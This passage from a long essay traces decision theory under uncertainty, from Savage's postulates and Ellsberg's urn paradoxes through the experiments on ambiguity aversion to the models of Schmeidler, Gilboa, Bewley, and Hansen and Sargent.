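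Zappia argues that Savage's connection with Cowles was a main reason why the views of Knight and Keynes lost influence. There is good evidence that Savage had influential support before he published his proof. Arrow's 1951 survey, in which he expressed doubts about Knight, was a Cowles paper, and in it he credited Savage with "important oral contributions". That year, the US Office of Naval Research began paying Cowles to study choice under uncertainty.

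It is harder to show that economists would have ignored Savage without this support. Koopmans backed the theory because he thought the argument was good, and other economists could have reached the same opinion by reading the book. Historians have also offered other explanations for the theory's success. Nicola Giocoli points to American business schools, which taught statistical decision theory in the 1960s. Ivan Moscati stresses that Paul Samuelson, a leading economist who had been sceptical, came to accept the sure-thing principle.

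Statisticians, for whom Savage wrote the book, never embraced his theory as economists did, which is the best evidence that the proof alone did not win economists over. But Cowles is only one possible reason for the difference. Economists already described people as consistent choosers, so they had to change very little to accept the postulates. Statisticians had successful methods that did not use personal probabilities. Savage had hoped to justify these methods with his theory, and in the preface to the 1972 edition he admitted that this had been a "rash and unfulfilled promise".

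The economist Milton Friedman, who had written two papers with Savage, drew a stronger conclusion. In his textbook *Price Theory*, he wrote that he had not referred to Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty "because I do not believe it is valid". He added, "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event", a passage John Kay quotes in his SUERF essay on radical uncertainty.

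Friedman was describing how people behave, but Savage had called his own postulates a "crude and shallow" theory when used to predict behaviour. Even if Friedman was right about everyone's behaviour, Knight's distinction could still be valid, because it depended on whether similar cases could establish a probability that other people could check.

Kay goes too far in claiming that without universal subjective probabilities, much of modern finance and macroeconomics would "fall away", including the standard theory of how to choose a portfolio of shares. An investor with long records of share prices can estimate probabilities from them, so the theory could still apply to investments of that kind, though not to a new invention or a war.

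In *Understanding Business Cycles* (1977), Robert Lucas gave economists a different reason to concentrate on measurable risk. He argued that assuming people behave rationally helps explain their behaviour when they face risk, but that economic reasoning is of no value under uncertainty. He therefore treated booms and slumps as repeated, similar events. This allowed him to assume that people's expectations match what tends to happen, an assumption that Savage's postulates do not require. A businessman who wondered in 1937 whether war would ruin his copper mine had no such series of events to learn from, so by Lucas's standard economists had nothing useful to say about his decision.

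## Ellsberg's urns and the experiments that followed

Savage knew that people sometimes break his postulates, but he expected them to change their choices once they noticed the conflict. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advised the military, found that some people didn't. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he described two urn problems in which many people make choices that no set of probabilities can explain.

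### Two problems with urns

One problem has two urns, each with 100 balls that are all red or black. The known urn has 50 of each colour, while the unknown urn may have any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A person wins $100 if he draws the colour he has bet on. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn. But they preferred to draw from the known urn whether they were betting on red or on black.

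Suppose such a person has a probability *p* that a ball from the unknown urn will be red, and so 1 − *p* that it will be black. His two choices imply that

1/2 > *p* and 1/2 > 1 − *p*.

The second inequality is the same as *p* > 1/2, so *p* would have to be both below and above one half. A small minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours. Their choices reverse both inequalities, so no value of *p* fits them either.

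The other problem has a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and there are four tickets:

| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Ticket 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Ticket 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Ticket 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer ticket 1 to ticket 2 and ticket 4 to ticket 3. In each case they pick the ticket whose number of winning balls they know, which is 30 for ticket 1 and 60 for ticket 4. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities of red, black and yellow, and count $100 as 1 and nothing as 0. Tickets 1 to 4 then have expected values of *r*, *b*, *r* + *y* and *b* + *y*.

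- Preferring ticket 1 to ticket 2 implies *r* > *b*.
- Preferring ticket 4 to ticket 3 implies *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*.
- Taking *y* from both sides leaves *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first line.

The proof works for any probability of red. A dislike of risk can't explain the choices either, because every ticket pays $100 or nothing, so only the chance of winning matters. These people break the sure-thing principle, because the two tickets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

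The contradiction disappears if the person suspects that somebody will stack the unknown urn against whichever colour he bets on. He then thinks red is unlikely when he bets on red and black is unlikely when he bets on black, so *p* is not the same number in both inequalities. Experimenters can reduce this suspicion by letting people pick the winning colour themselves.

Ellsberg reported that many people still preferred to bet on red from the known urn when it had only 49 red balls to 51 black ones, so they were not merely breaking a tie. Seeing one red and one black ball from the unknown urn made them slightly less reluctant to bet on it, but they would still pay much less for that bet than for one on the known urn.

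### Ellsberg's informal trials

Ellsberg put the problems to colleagues and others "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions" and gave no percentages. This was weak evidence that the pattern is common, although he could cite an almost identical experiment by the economist John Chipman. He also named clever people who broke the postulates despite understanding them, so his evidence that this happens was stronger.

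The economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the postulates, or said they would. Jacob Marschak, a former director of the Cowles Commission, broke them cheerfully. Ellsberg also reported that Savage himself, when last tested, had wanted to keep breaking the sure-thing principle. Ellsberg said he had been reluctant to test him again.

Savage had changed his mind about a similar problem before. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between lotteries with stated probabilities, and Savage's choices violated his own principle. He later reversed one of them and said he had corrected an error. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, found no sign in Savage's papers that he ever did the same with Ellsberg's urns, or that he disputed Ellsberg's account of him, even in private.

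Ellsberg discovered late in his research that Knight had already described a bet on the unknown urn. Knight had expected people to act as though the chances were equal, but Ellsberg's respondents did not. If they had, Ellsberg pointed out, Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty would have mattered little for conduct. He thought Savage's postulates gave the distinction a testable meaning that it lacked in Knight's work, since an observer could now check whether a person's choices fit any probabilities.

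Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for the state of someone whose information about probabilities is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. A large amount of evidence does not remove ambiguity if the evidence conflicts, so ambiguity is not just a lack of what Keynes called weight. Ellsberg imagined an American who knows nothing about cricket. The American would probably follow Savage's theory when betting on a coin toss to decide whether England or Australia bats first, but he might not if he had to bet heavily on which side would win the match.

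Ellsberg also imagined how a cautious person might defend his choices. This person's best estimate is that half the balls in the unknown urn are red, but he knows he has little evidence for this, so he asks how badly he might do if the estimate is wrong. A follower of Savage would object that he is counting the bad possibilities twice, because his estimate already reflects them. The cautious person answers that when he can't choose between several reasonable probabilities, he prefers a bet whose value depends little on which is right.

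That defence works better for a series of bets than for a single one. Suppose someone bets on red 100 times, replacing the ball after each draw. With the known urn he expects 50 wins, with a standard deviation of 5. With the unknown urn, if he considers every composition equally likely, he also expects 50 wins, but the standard deviation is about 29, because the urn may have hardly any red balls. Anyone who dislikes risk should prefer the known urn here, and Savage would agree. But for a single draw, he estimates the chance of winning at one half with either urn. If he still prefers the known urn, he may be following a habit that is sensible for repeated bets but doesn't help him with this one.

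Ellsberg counted himself among such people, but did not claim to have proved them right. He admitted that conversations with the economist Thomas Schelling had raised doubts about their reasoning. But he did not find the arguments against them compelling, and thought it out of the question to dismiss their behaviour as irrational.

### Raiffa's coin

The statistician Howard Raiffa replied in the same issue of the journal. Ellsberg had reported that Raiffa was himself inclined to break the postulates but felt guilty about it. Raiffa pointed out that a person can turn the unknown urn into a known chance by tossing a fair coin and betting on red if it lands heads and black if it lands tails. Whatever the proportion *p* of red balls, the probability of winning is

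½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½.

So the unknown urn is no worse than the known one. If the known urn has only 49 winning balls, tossing the coin gives a better chance of winning, whatever the unknown urn contains.

The coin can also be used against the choices in the single-urn problem. Someone who prefers ticket 1 to ticket 2 and ticket 4 to ticket 3 could be offered two packages:

| Ball drawn | Ticket 1 on heads, ticket 4 on tails | Ticket 2 on heads, ticket 3 on tails |
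|---|---|---|
| Red | Wins on heads | Wins on tails |
| Black | Wins on tails | Wins on heads |
| Yellow | Wins on tails | Wins on tails |

Both packages give an even chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball. But whichever way the coin lands, the left-hand package gives him a ticket he likes better, so it seems he should prefer it. This looks like a serious inconsistency. However, the argument that one package must be better because it is better on both heads and tails applies sure-thing reasoning to the coin. Someone who rejects that reasoning for coloured balls may also reject it here and judge each package as a whole.

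Tossing a coin to choose a colour assumes less, but it still assumes that the person can choose the colour and will stick to the result. Ellsberg noted that his own questions never allowed a choice of colour, because he asked about red from one urn or the other and then separately about black. And if the coin lands heads, the person holds a bet on red from the unknown urn, the bet he disliked in the first place, so he may want to toss again.

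Many later experimenters supplied the coin unintentionally. They asked each subject which urn he would bet on for red and then for black, and paid for one of the two choices picked at random. If *p* is the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn, someone who chooses that urn both times wins with probability ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is ½, as if he had tossed a coin. If he sees this, he has no reason to avoid the unknown urn.

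Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, therefore asked each person for only one choice. One urn held 49 white balls and 51 red, and the other held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Everyone could bet on white, green or yellow. Some could also choose a coin bet, in which someone else would toss a coin after the draw to decide between green and yellow, so that nobody could go back on the result.

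Before choosing, some people watched a short video explaining that the coin wins half the time whichever ball comes out. Others also watched a matching video, which explained that once the coin has landed, nobody knows the probability of winning. Neither video recommended a choice.

| | Bet on white, no coin bet offered | Bet on white, coin bet offered | Chose the coin bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 26 of 58 (45%) | 20 of 54 (37%) | 14 of 54 (26%) |
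| Video on Raiffa's argument | 12 of 44 (27%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Both videos | 35 of 60 (58%) | 13 of 56 (23%) | 31 of 56 (55%) |

When the coin bet was on offer, the videos changed people's choices significantly, even though they contained no new facts about the urns or the prize. Some people must have misunderstood the problem at first, which makes it harder to treat choices in these experiments as settled preferences.

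Kuzmics and colleagues nevertheless think that people find ambiguity aversion, a preference for known over unknown probabilities, reasonable on reflection. After both videos, only 23% bet on white when they could choose the coin bet, but 58% did when they could only imagine tossing a coin. This difference is too large to be chance, although the researchers decided to test it after seeing the data. The rise from 45% to 58% without a coin bet could easily be chance. Some of the 58% may also have accepted Raiffa's argument but doubted that they could toss a fair coin in their heads.

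A companion experiment, *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022), replaced the coin with two sample draws from the unknown urn. A person could plan to bet on the colour of the first ball he saw. If the proportion of green balls is *p*, this plan wins with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

which is never less than one half. So even without a coin there was a plan that beat the 49% chance on white. People still made choices much like those Ellsberg had described, so a wish to avoid unknown probabilities cannot fully explain them.

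### Savage asks for better axioms

Savage never answered Ellsberg in print, but Zappia found his reactions in letters. In March 1962 Savage told de Finetti that there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was saying, and that he found it hard to think clearly about the subject. That May, Ellsberg sent Savage his doctoral thesis, which he described as a 400-page letter designed to change Savage's mind. The thesis did not persuade Savage, who had already told the economist William Fellner, another critic of the theory in the same symposium, that Ellsberg's ideas were not a step forward as a guide to how people should choose.

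Fellner thought it arbitrary to forbid people to treat shaky judgements differently from firm ones. Savage replied in June 1963 that his assumptions did not fully satisfy him either, but were "still almost the best I know how to propose". He asked which one Fellner would give up, and Fellner picked the sure-thing principle. Savage wanted a replacement of the same mathematical kind, and wrote that he trusted he "would not be blind to a better system".

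Savage's demand was reasonable for someone who needed a theory to use in statistics, since an imperfect method can be better than none. But it does not justify the sure-thing principle, because a person can show that a rule leads to a bad choice in one case without having a complete set of rules to replace it. Ellsberg had proposed a formula that gave extra weight to the worst reasonable probabilities, but neither he nor Fellner could derive their ideas from axioms, and economists did not meet Savage's demand until the 1980s.

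### Explaining the axiom to people who break it

Raiffa thought that people who broke the postulates needed teaching. He reported that students who initially broke them changed their choices to comply after he showed them another way of looking at the problem. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in 1974 in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*. They gave 29 people versions of Allais's and Ellsberg's problems, showed them arguments against their choices, and asked them to choose again. The most common response was still to break the sure-thing principle. But the sample was small, and no money depended on the answers.

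Nearly fifty years later, researchers repeated the test on Allais's problem with 147 people who were paid according to their choices. About 41% broke the sure-thing principle before reading an argument, and about the same proportion did so afterwards, but many individuals had changed their minds. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 switched to obeying it after reading an argument for it, while 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to breaking it after reading an argument against it. The argument for the principle persuaded a larger share of its readers, which helps Raiffa's case, but the 33 people who gave up the principle so easily had not held it very firmly.

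In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, then gave them decision problems. Eighty-three percent wanted to follow the sure-thing principle, but three-quarters of those people then broke it. When they saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices, 16% gave up the rule, and about half did neither. This experiment and the larger replication both used known probabilities, so they test the principle but not the effect of ambiguity.

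### Why people prefer the known urn

Chip Heath and Tversky showed in *Preference and Belief* (1991) that the obvious explanation, a dislike of unknown probabilities, does not hold in general. They asked people questions, had them estimate how likely their answers were to be right, and offered them a choice between betting on an answer and playing a lottery with the same probability of winning. People who felt they knew the subject preferred to bet on their own answers, and would even pay extra to do so. Someone who knows football and is 70% sure of a result will often prefer betting on it to playing a lottery with 70 winning tickets out of 100, although his 70% is much vaguer than the lottery's.

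Heath and Tversky concluded that people avoid bets that make them feel ignorant. Craig Fox and Tversky then studied what causes that feeling. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (1995), they asked 141 students how much they would pay for a ticket that paid $100 if they correctly guessed the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. Students who considered both bags offered an average of about $24 for the bag whose mix of colours was known and $15 for the one whose mix was unknown. Students who saw only one bag offered about $18, whichever bag it was.

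On this evidence, the students gave the unknown bag a low price mainly because there was a better-understood bag beside it. Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin found in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox* (2001) that the difference shrank when people saw only one bet, but did not disappear. Most important decisions do not include an alternative with known odds, so Ellsberg's problems may exaggerate how much ambiguity matters to people elsewhere.

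Yoram Halevy tested whether people are simply bad at combining probabilities. In *Ellsberg Revisited* (2007), he had 142 people put prices on bets on four urns, each with ten balls that were red or black:

- one had five balls of each colour;
- one had an unknown mixture;
- one had a number of red balls picked at random from 0 to 10;
- one was equally likely to be all red or all black.

The chance of drawing red is exactly one half for every urn except the one with the unknown mixture, yet most people priced these even-chance urns differently from one another. Almost everyone who gave them the same price also gave the unknown urn that price, and almost everyone who priced them differently also treated the unknown urn differently.

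Kuzmics and colleagues call the failure to combine such chances a mathematical mistake. If it is, Halevy's result suggests that many of Ellsberg's respondents made a similar one. But a person could know that the overall chance is one half and still dislike the urn that is all one colour, because the result is settled before he draws. Kuzmics and colleagues also note that Abdellaoui and colleagues (2015) found a much weaker association between the two kinds of choice than Halevy did.

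Ellsberg's account of a cautious person does not explain how people choose when a gain is unlikely. Suppose one urn holds ten balls of each of ten colours, another holds an unknown mixture of those colours, and a person wins if he draws the colour he bet on. Many people prefer the unknown urn, although it may not contain their colour. If someone prefers it whichever colour he bets on, he must be giving each colour in that urn a probability above 10%, so his ten probabilities add up to more than 100%.

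Stephen Dimmock, Roy Kouwenberg and Peter Wakker found this pattern outside the laboratory in *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample* (2016), a survey of Dutch people. Respondents tended to treat unknown chances as closer to even than they were, which made them favour long shots and avoid likely wins. In *Ambiguity Aversion Is Not Universal* (2018), Martin Kocher, Amrei Lahno and Stefan Trautmann found aversion to ambiguity for moderately likely gains, but no general aversion for unlikely gains or for losses. Caution can't explain why people seek out an unknown urn with ten colours, though it may explain why they avoid one with two.

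### How common ambiguity aversion is

Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets reviewed the urn experiments in 2015. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) says they found slightly more than 50% of subjects to be ambiguity-averse across 40 studies. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) gives a median of 59% across 39 studies. On either account, Ellsberg's pattern is common but far from universal.

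More careful studies of ambiguity aversion often find less of it. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, varied the known probability until people became indifferent between the known and unknown bets. They found that assuming people treat the unknown colours as equally likely predicted their choices better than rival theories did, and that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect. Kuzmics and colleagues report that when several studies asked the same people to choose repeatedly, few chose consistently, and most of those who did were neutral towards ambiguity.

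*What I Disbelieve* reports that only 6.4% of participants were ambiguity-averse when they rated how strongly they disbelieved each statement about the urn. It suggests that ambiguity aversion may be an artefact of particular experimental designs. But the participants rated beliefs rather than choosing bets. Ellsberg's cautious person thinks red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn but still prefers to bet on the known one. A study of beliefs alone would count him as ambiguity-neutral, so the low figure is no evidence against Ellsberg.

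*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent test of choices. It reanalyses an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided money among three assets, each paying out in a different state. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion, like the black and yellow balls. People could avoid the ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the two uncertain assets. A second experiment was identical except that people knew all three probabilities were 1/3.

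No one's choices fitted expected utility perfectly, and only 20 of the 154 people chose as if they had any stable set of preferences. So Dembo and colleagues calculated how much of their budget each person wasted through inconsistent choices. Judged against expected utility with equal probabilities, 28.6% of people wasted less than a tenth of their budget. People's choices fitted expected utility about as well whether or not they knew the probabilities.

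On average, people were slightly averse to ambiguity, but they differed widely. A model that gave extra weight to the worse of the two uncertain outcomes better fitted the choices of 42.9% of them, while a model with equal fixed probabilities that did not require expected utility better fitted those of 44.8%. So unknown probabilities affect many people's choices, but they are not the main reason people depart from Savage's theory, since people make many of the same mistakes with known probabilities.

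### From how people choose to how they should

These experiments refute Friedman's claim that people act as if they had a probability for everything, at least as an account of individual choices. They do not refute Savage's theory, which is about how people should choose.

Ellsberg hoped to connect the two questions through reflection. Kuzmics and colleagues likewise call a choice reasonable, from the person's own point of view, if the person still makes it after thinking it through. By this test many of Ellsberg's respondents were reasonable. But reflection does not always remove errors. A gambler may think for hours and still believe that a fair coin is due to land heads. Experimenters can show him that he is wrong by tossing the coin, but they cannot show anyone that he should have preferred an unknown urn by drawing from it. Counting how many people change their minds is not a reliable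 test either, because some give way to any argument an experimenter shows them.

Ambiguity aversion can cost a person money. Suppose a man owns two tickets on the same draw from the unknown urn, one paying $100 on red and the other $100 on black. He values each separately at $35 and sells each for $40. Together the tickets were certain to pay $100, so he has lost $20. To avoid the loss, he has to notice this and value the tickets together.

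*Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) shows that an employer can profit from a worker's ambiguity aversion by leaving the terms of his pay vague, but only if the worker can't choose his actions at random. Random choice protects him as Raiffa's coin does, if he keeps to the result. A follower of Savage avoids both losses without these precautions, which is a practical advantage of having a single probability.

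## Economic theories without a single probability

Savage had asked his critics to replace his theory with one of the same mathematical kind, and in the 1980s economists produced several. The Israeli economists David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa and the American Truman Bewley kept his method of deriving a rule from axioms but gave up the single probability. Other economists thought this still conceded too much to Savage. George Shackle, Paul Davidson and, more recently, John Kay and Mervyn King argued that people face radical uncertainty, in which nobody can list everything that might happen.

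### Weights that need not add up to one

Schmeidler circulated his theory in 1982 and published it in 1989 as *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*. He dropped the rule that the probabilities of exclusive events add up. With Ellsberg's unknown urn of red and black balls, a person might give each colour a weight of 0.4, although he is certain that the ball will be one or the other. The missing 0.2 reflects how little he knows about the urn. A $100 bet on either colour is then worth $40 to him, while a bet on the known urn is worth $50.

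He can't simply multiply each payment by its weight, because a ticket that pays $100 on both colours would then be worth only $80. Schmeidler used a method devised by the French mathematician Gustave Choquet. The person starts with the least he can get and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the weight of the event that brings it. A ticket that pays $100 on red and $30 on black is worth

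$30 + 0.4 × ($100 − $30) = $58,

and a ticket that pays $100 either way is worth $100. In the first sum, red counts for 0.4 and black for 0.6. If the payments were the other way round, red would count for 0.6. The missing 0.2 always goes to whichever colour is worse for him.

Schmeidler justified this by weakening the rule that shared outcomes should not affect a choice. Adding a bet on black to two options may sensibly change how a cautious person ranks them, because it can offset a bet on red in one option but not the other. Schmeidler therefore applied the rule only to bets that do well and badly in the same circumstances and so cannot offset each other.

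The weights can also add up to more than one, unless a further axiom requires the person to dislike uncertainty. Someone who prefers the unknown ten-colour urn could give each colour a weight of 0.12, for a total of 1.2.

### Judging a bet by its worst probability

Gilboa and Schmeidler offered a simpler explanation of Ellsberg's choices in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal publication 1989). A person who knows too little to settle on one probability considers a set of them. He works out the expected value of each bet under every probability in the set and judges the bet by the lowest result.

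In Ellsberg's single urn, 30 balls are red and 60 are black or yellow. The probability of red is 1/3, and the probability of black may be anything from 0 to 2/3. A winning ticket pays $100.

| Ticket | Wins on | Worst composition for this ticket | Value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Any | $33.33 |
| 2 | Black | No black balls | $0 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | No yellow balls | $33.33 |
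| 4 | Black or yellow | Any | $66.67 |

The person makes the usual choices, ticket 1 over ticket 2 and ticket 4 over ticket 3, because he judges ticket 2 as if the urn had no black balls and ticket 3 as if it had 60. He would make the same choices without taking such extreme possibilities seriously. For example, if he thinks the probability of black is between 1/4 and 5/12, he values ticket 2 at $25 and ticket 3 at $58.33, still less than tickets 1 and 4 respectively.

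Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy their axioms chooses as if he followed this rule, and that only one closed, convex set of probabilities fits his choices. (A convex set contains every mixture of its members.) They kept completeness and transitivity, and replaced the sure-thing principle with two weaker conditions. First, if a person prefers one bet to another, mixing both with the same *fixed* outcome must not reverse his preference. Second, if he is indifferent between two bets, he must like a mixture of them at least as much as either.

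The second condition allows for hedging. Someone who follows this rule accepts Raiffa's argument that tossing a coin to choose between red and black removes the ambiguity, provided the toss comes after the draw.

The rule often agrees with Schmeidler's. Weights of 0.4 on red and on black correspond to a probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6. At the worst of these probabilities, 0.4, the ticket that pays $100 on red and $30 on black is worth (0.4 × $100) + (0.6 × $30) = $58, as before. Gilboa and Schmeidler noted that the two theories differ in other cases, because not every set of probabilities corresponds to suitable weights.

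A person who looks only at the worst probability ignores everything else in the set, which can make him extremely cautious. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a milder rule in 2005, in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. Suppose someone thinks the chance of winning $100 is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. He could take the square roots of the two expected values, average them and square the result:

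((√20 + √80) / 2)² = 45.

The bet is worth $45 to him, compared with $50 if he ignored the ambiguity and $20 if he considered only the worst case. But he now needs a probability for each probability, and Savage had already worried that there is no natural place to stop. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) survey many other models, which differ in how much ambiguity aversion they allow, but none specifies which probabilities belong in a person's set.

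### Bewley's default option

Bewley gave up completeness instead. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, which he wrote in 1986 and published in 2002, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability he considers. If one option is better under some of these probabilities and worse under others, he has no preference between the two. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that the person keeps his present plan unless he finds an alternative he prefers.

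Knight's manufacturer illustrates the difference between Bewley's theory and the worst-case rule. Suppose he thinks the chance that demand will grow is somewhere between his rival's figure of one in two and his own earlier figure of three in four. The expected income from his £200,000 extension is then between £190,000 and £225,000. On the worst-case rule he does not build, because £190,000 is less than the cost. On Bewley's theory he has no preference, so he keeps to his existing plan. If he planned to leave the factory alone, he does nothing. If he had already decided to build, he goes ahead, even though he could still cancel without losing anything.

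Bewley's theory also allows Keynes's man to have no preference between going for his walk and staying at home. Keynes would have let him decide on a whim, but under Bewley's theory he keeps to whatever he had planned.

Bewley's rule does not by itself produce Ellsberg's choices. Ticket 1 is better than ticket 2 if the urn has fewer than 30 black balls and worse if it has more, so the person has no preference between them. The same is true of tickets 3 and 4. He makes the usual choices only if tickets 1 and 4 are his defaults. But his preferences do satisfy the sure-thing principle, because he compares the options under one probability at a time.

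Inertia prevents him from being led through a series of exchanges back to a plan he gave up, since he only exchanges a plan for one he considers better. But his decision now depends on what counts as his present plan. This is clear for a company that already has a factory, but less so for a government facing a new disease without an existing policy.

### Distrusted models and household savings

The macroeconomists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent wanted to describe people who have a model of the economy but do not trust it. In work that they collected in *Robustness* (2008), they borrowed a method from engineers, who design controls that still function when their model of a machine is slightly wrong. The decision-maker considers probabilities close to those of his model as well as the model's own. He imagines an opponent who picks whichever probabilities hurt him most but pays a penalty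 for moving away from the model. For a given action, the opponent picks the probabilities *Q* that minimise

expected value under *Q* + θ × distance of *Q* from the model.

The distance is a standard statistical measure called relative entropy, and θ shows how much the decision-maker trusts his model. Suppose the model gives a 75% chance that an investment will pay 100 and a 25% chance that it will pay nothing. If θ is 100, the opponent lowers the chance of success to about 52%. With the penalty added back, the investment is worth about 64, compared with 75 for someone who trusted the model completely. The value approaches 75 as θ rises, and approaches the worst payoff, zero, as θ falls towards zero.

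This gives economists a way to study caution without abandoning their models. It also suggests why investors might demand a high return on shares even if they don't dislike risk very much. But economists can't easily tell distrust of a model from a strong dislike of risk from share prices alone, since both lower what investors will pay.

Stephen Dimmock, Roy Kouwenberg, Olivia Mitchell and Kim Peijnenburg therefore measured ambiguity aversion separately. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Household Portfolio Choice Puzzles* (2016), they asked a representative sample of Americans to choose between urns with known and unknown contents, and compared the answers with what their households owned. People who were more averse to ambiguity were less likely to own shares, and held less of their wealth in them. They were less likely to own foreign shares but more likely to own shares in the company they worked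 for. They were also more likely to sell shares during the financial crisis.

These are correlations, and something else about the respondents could be causing them. But a general dislike of risk doesn't easily explain the whole pattern, because shares in one's employer are very risky. If the company fails, an employee loses both his job and the savings he put in them. The finding fits better with Heath and Tversky's idea that people will bet on what they feel they know.

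### Why an ambiguity-averse person may refuse free information

Most of these theories concern a single choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, asked what happens when people learn something and choose again. They concluded that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding information or being influenced by money already spent.

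Suppose a woman who follows the worst-case rule must choose between ticket 3, which wins on red or yellow, and ticket 4, which wins on black or yellow. She prefers ticket 4, because 60 of the 90 balls are certain to be black or yellow. Someone now offers to tell her, before she chooses, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both tickets win. If it isn't, she revises each of her probabilities:

- if all 60 uncertain balls are black, the chance of red is now 30/90, or 1/3;
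- if all 60 are yellow, the ball must be red.

The chance of red is therefore at least 1/3, while black may have no chance at all. She takes ticket 3, although she had planned to take ticket 4, and she can foresee this switch. Accepting the information would in effect give her ticket 3, which is worth $33.33 to her today, while refusing it would let her have ticket 4, which is worth $66.67. So she would pay up to $33.33 not to be told.

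She could instead resolve to keep to her plan, but then her choices can depend on money she has already spent. Suppose she is going to bet on red or black, and can first pay $30 to have her ticket win on yellow as well. If she doesn't pay, her best bet is red, worth $33.33. If she pays, her best plan is to bet on black, which gives her a ticket on black or yellow worth $66.67, or $36.67 after subtracting the $30. So she pays, then learns that the ball is not yellow, and the $30 has bought her nothing. To keep to her plan she must bet on black, but if she hadn't paid she would bet on red, with the same balls left in play.

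Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replied that economists had long known about such cases and that there is nothing irrational about them. A theory can fully satisfy only two of three demands at once: that it allow every kind of attitude to ambiguity, that people ignore possibilities that did not happen, and that they always carry out their plans. On his account, the woman refuses the answer because hearing it would stop her from carrying out the plan she prefers, not because she dislikes information. She is like a smoker who throws away his cigarettes because he is trying to quit. If she could bind herself to ticket 4, she would have no reason to avoid the answer.

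Siniscalchi also gave a case in which the information would be useful. Suppose that, without it, she can choose between a bet that wins on red or yellow and a bet that wins only on black. If she learns whether the ball is yellow before choosing, she could plan to bet on yellow when it is and on black when it isn't, and so win on any of the 60 black or yellow balls. But she knows that if she learns the ball isn't yellow, she will choose red over black. She will then win on red or yellow, which she could have had without the information, so her inability to keep to the plan exactly cancels the information's value.

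Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the comparison with smoking. They argued that a craving for cigarettes comes from the body, whereas a set of probabilities is something a person made up to help her think, and she can change it if she doesn't like the choices it leads to. Siniscalchi answered that we should assume she has already thought it over and kept her preferences, and that calling them unreasonable after that only expresses one's own taste.

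He is right that her choices contain no logical contradiction. But assuming that she has already reconsidered does not address whether she would, and a third of the prize is a lot to give up to avoid a true answer. The experiments with Raiffa's coin suggest that at least some people would change their minds once they saw the consequences. Others might accept the loss, since they could avoid it only by adopting a probability they do not believe in.

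Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found a way to prevent the conflict, and their method has been popular in applied work. They required the set of probabilities to include every combination of what the person might believe before the news and what she might believe after it. But in this example, one combination is that yellow has no chance and that a ball that isn't yellow must be red. She would have to take seriously an urn of nothing but red balls, although she knows that only 30 are red. Ticket 4 would then be worth nothing in the worst case, so she would no longer make Ellsberg's choice.

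In a different reply, Klaus Nehring proposed that a rational person facing ambiguity looks for choices that hold up well across the probabilities she considers, and does not try to avoid ambiguity as such. Whether a choice is robust depends on the other options, so he thought she could legitimately break the usual rules of consistency.

### Whether an arbitrary probability is more rational

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage’s Axioms?*, conceded that the worst-case rule is not perfectly rational but argued that Savage's theory isn't either. They imagined a university talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". Someone who has never heard either word, and doesn't know whether they refer to enzymes or ancient grammar, could say there is a 72.3% chance that all cydophines are abordites without breaking any of Savage's axioms, but it would be odd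 to call this rational. A man who is certain that smoking is harmless, and so never changes his mind whatever the evidence, can also satisfy the axioms.

Gilboa and colleagues concluded that beliefs should be justified by evidence as well as consistent with each other, and that people sometimes have to trade one off against the other. One of their examples is a government deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Attacking is the best policy if the chance that the country is building them is 90%, but not if it is 20%, and the government's experts disagree. The government would find it hard to defend a war with a figure of 90% that somebody had picked only to satisfy the axioms. They suggested that it could keep the peace by default, as in Bewley's theory, or prepare for the worst.

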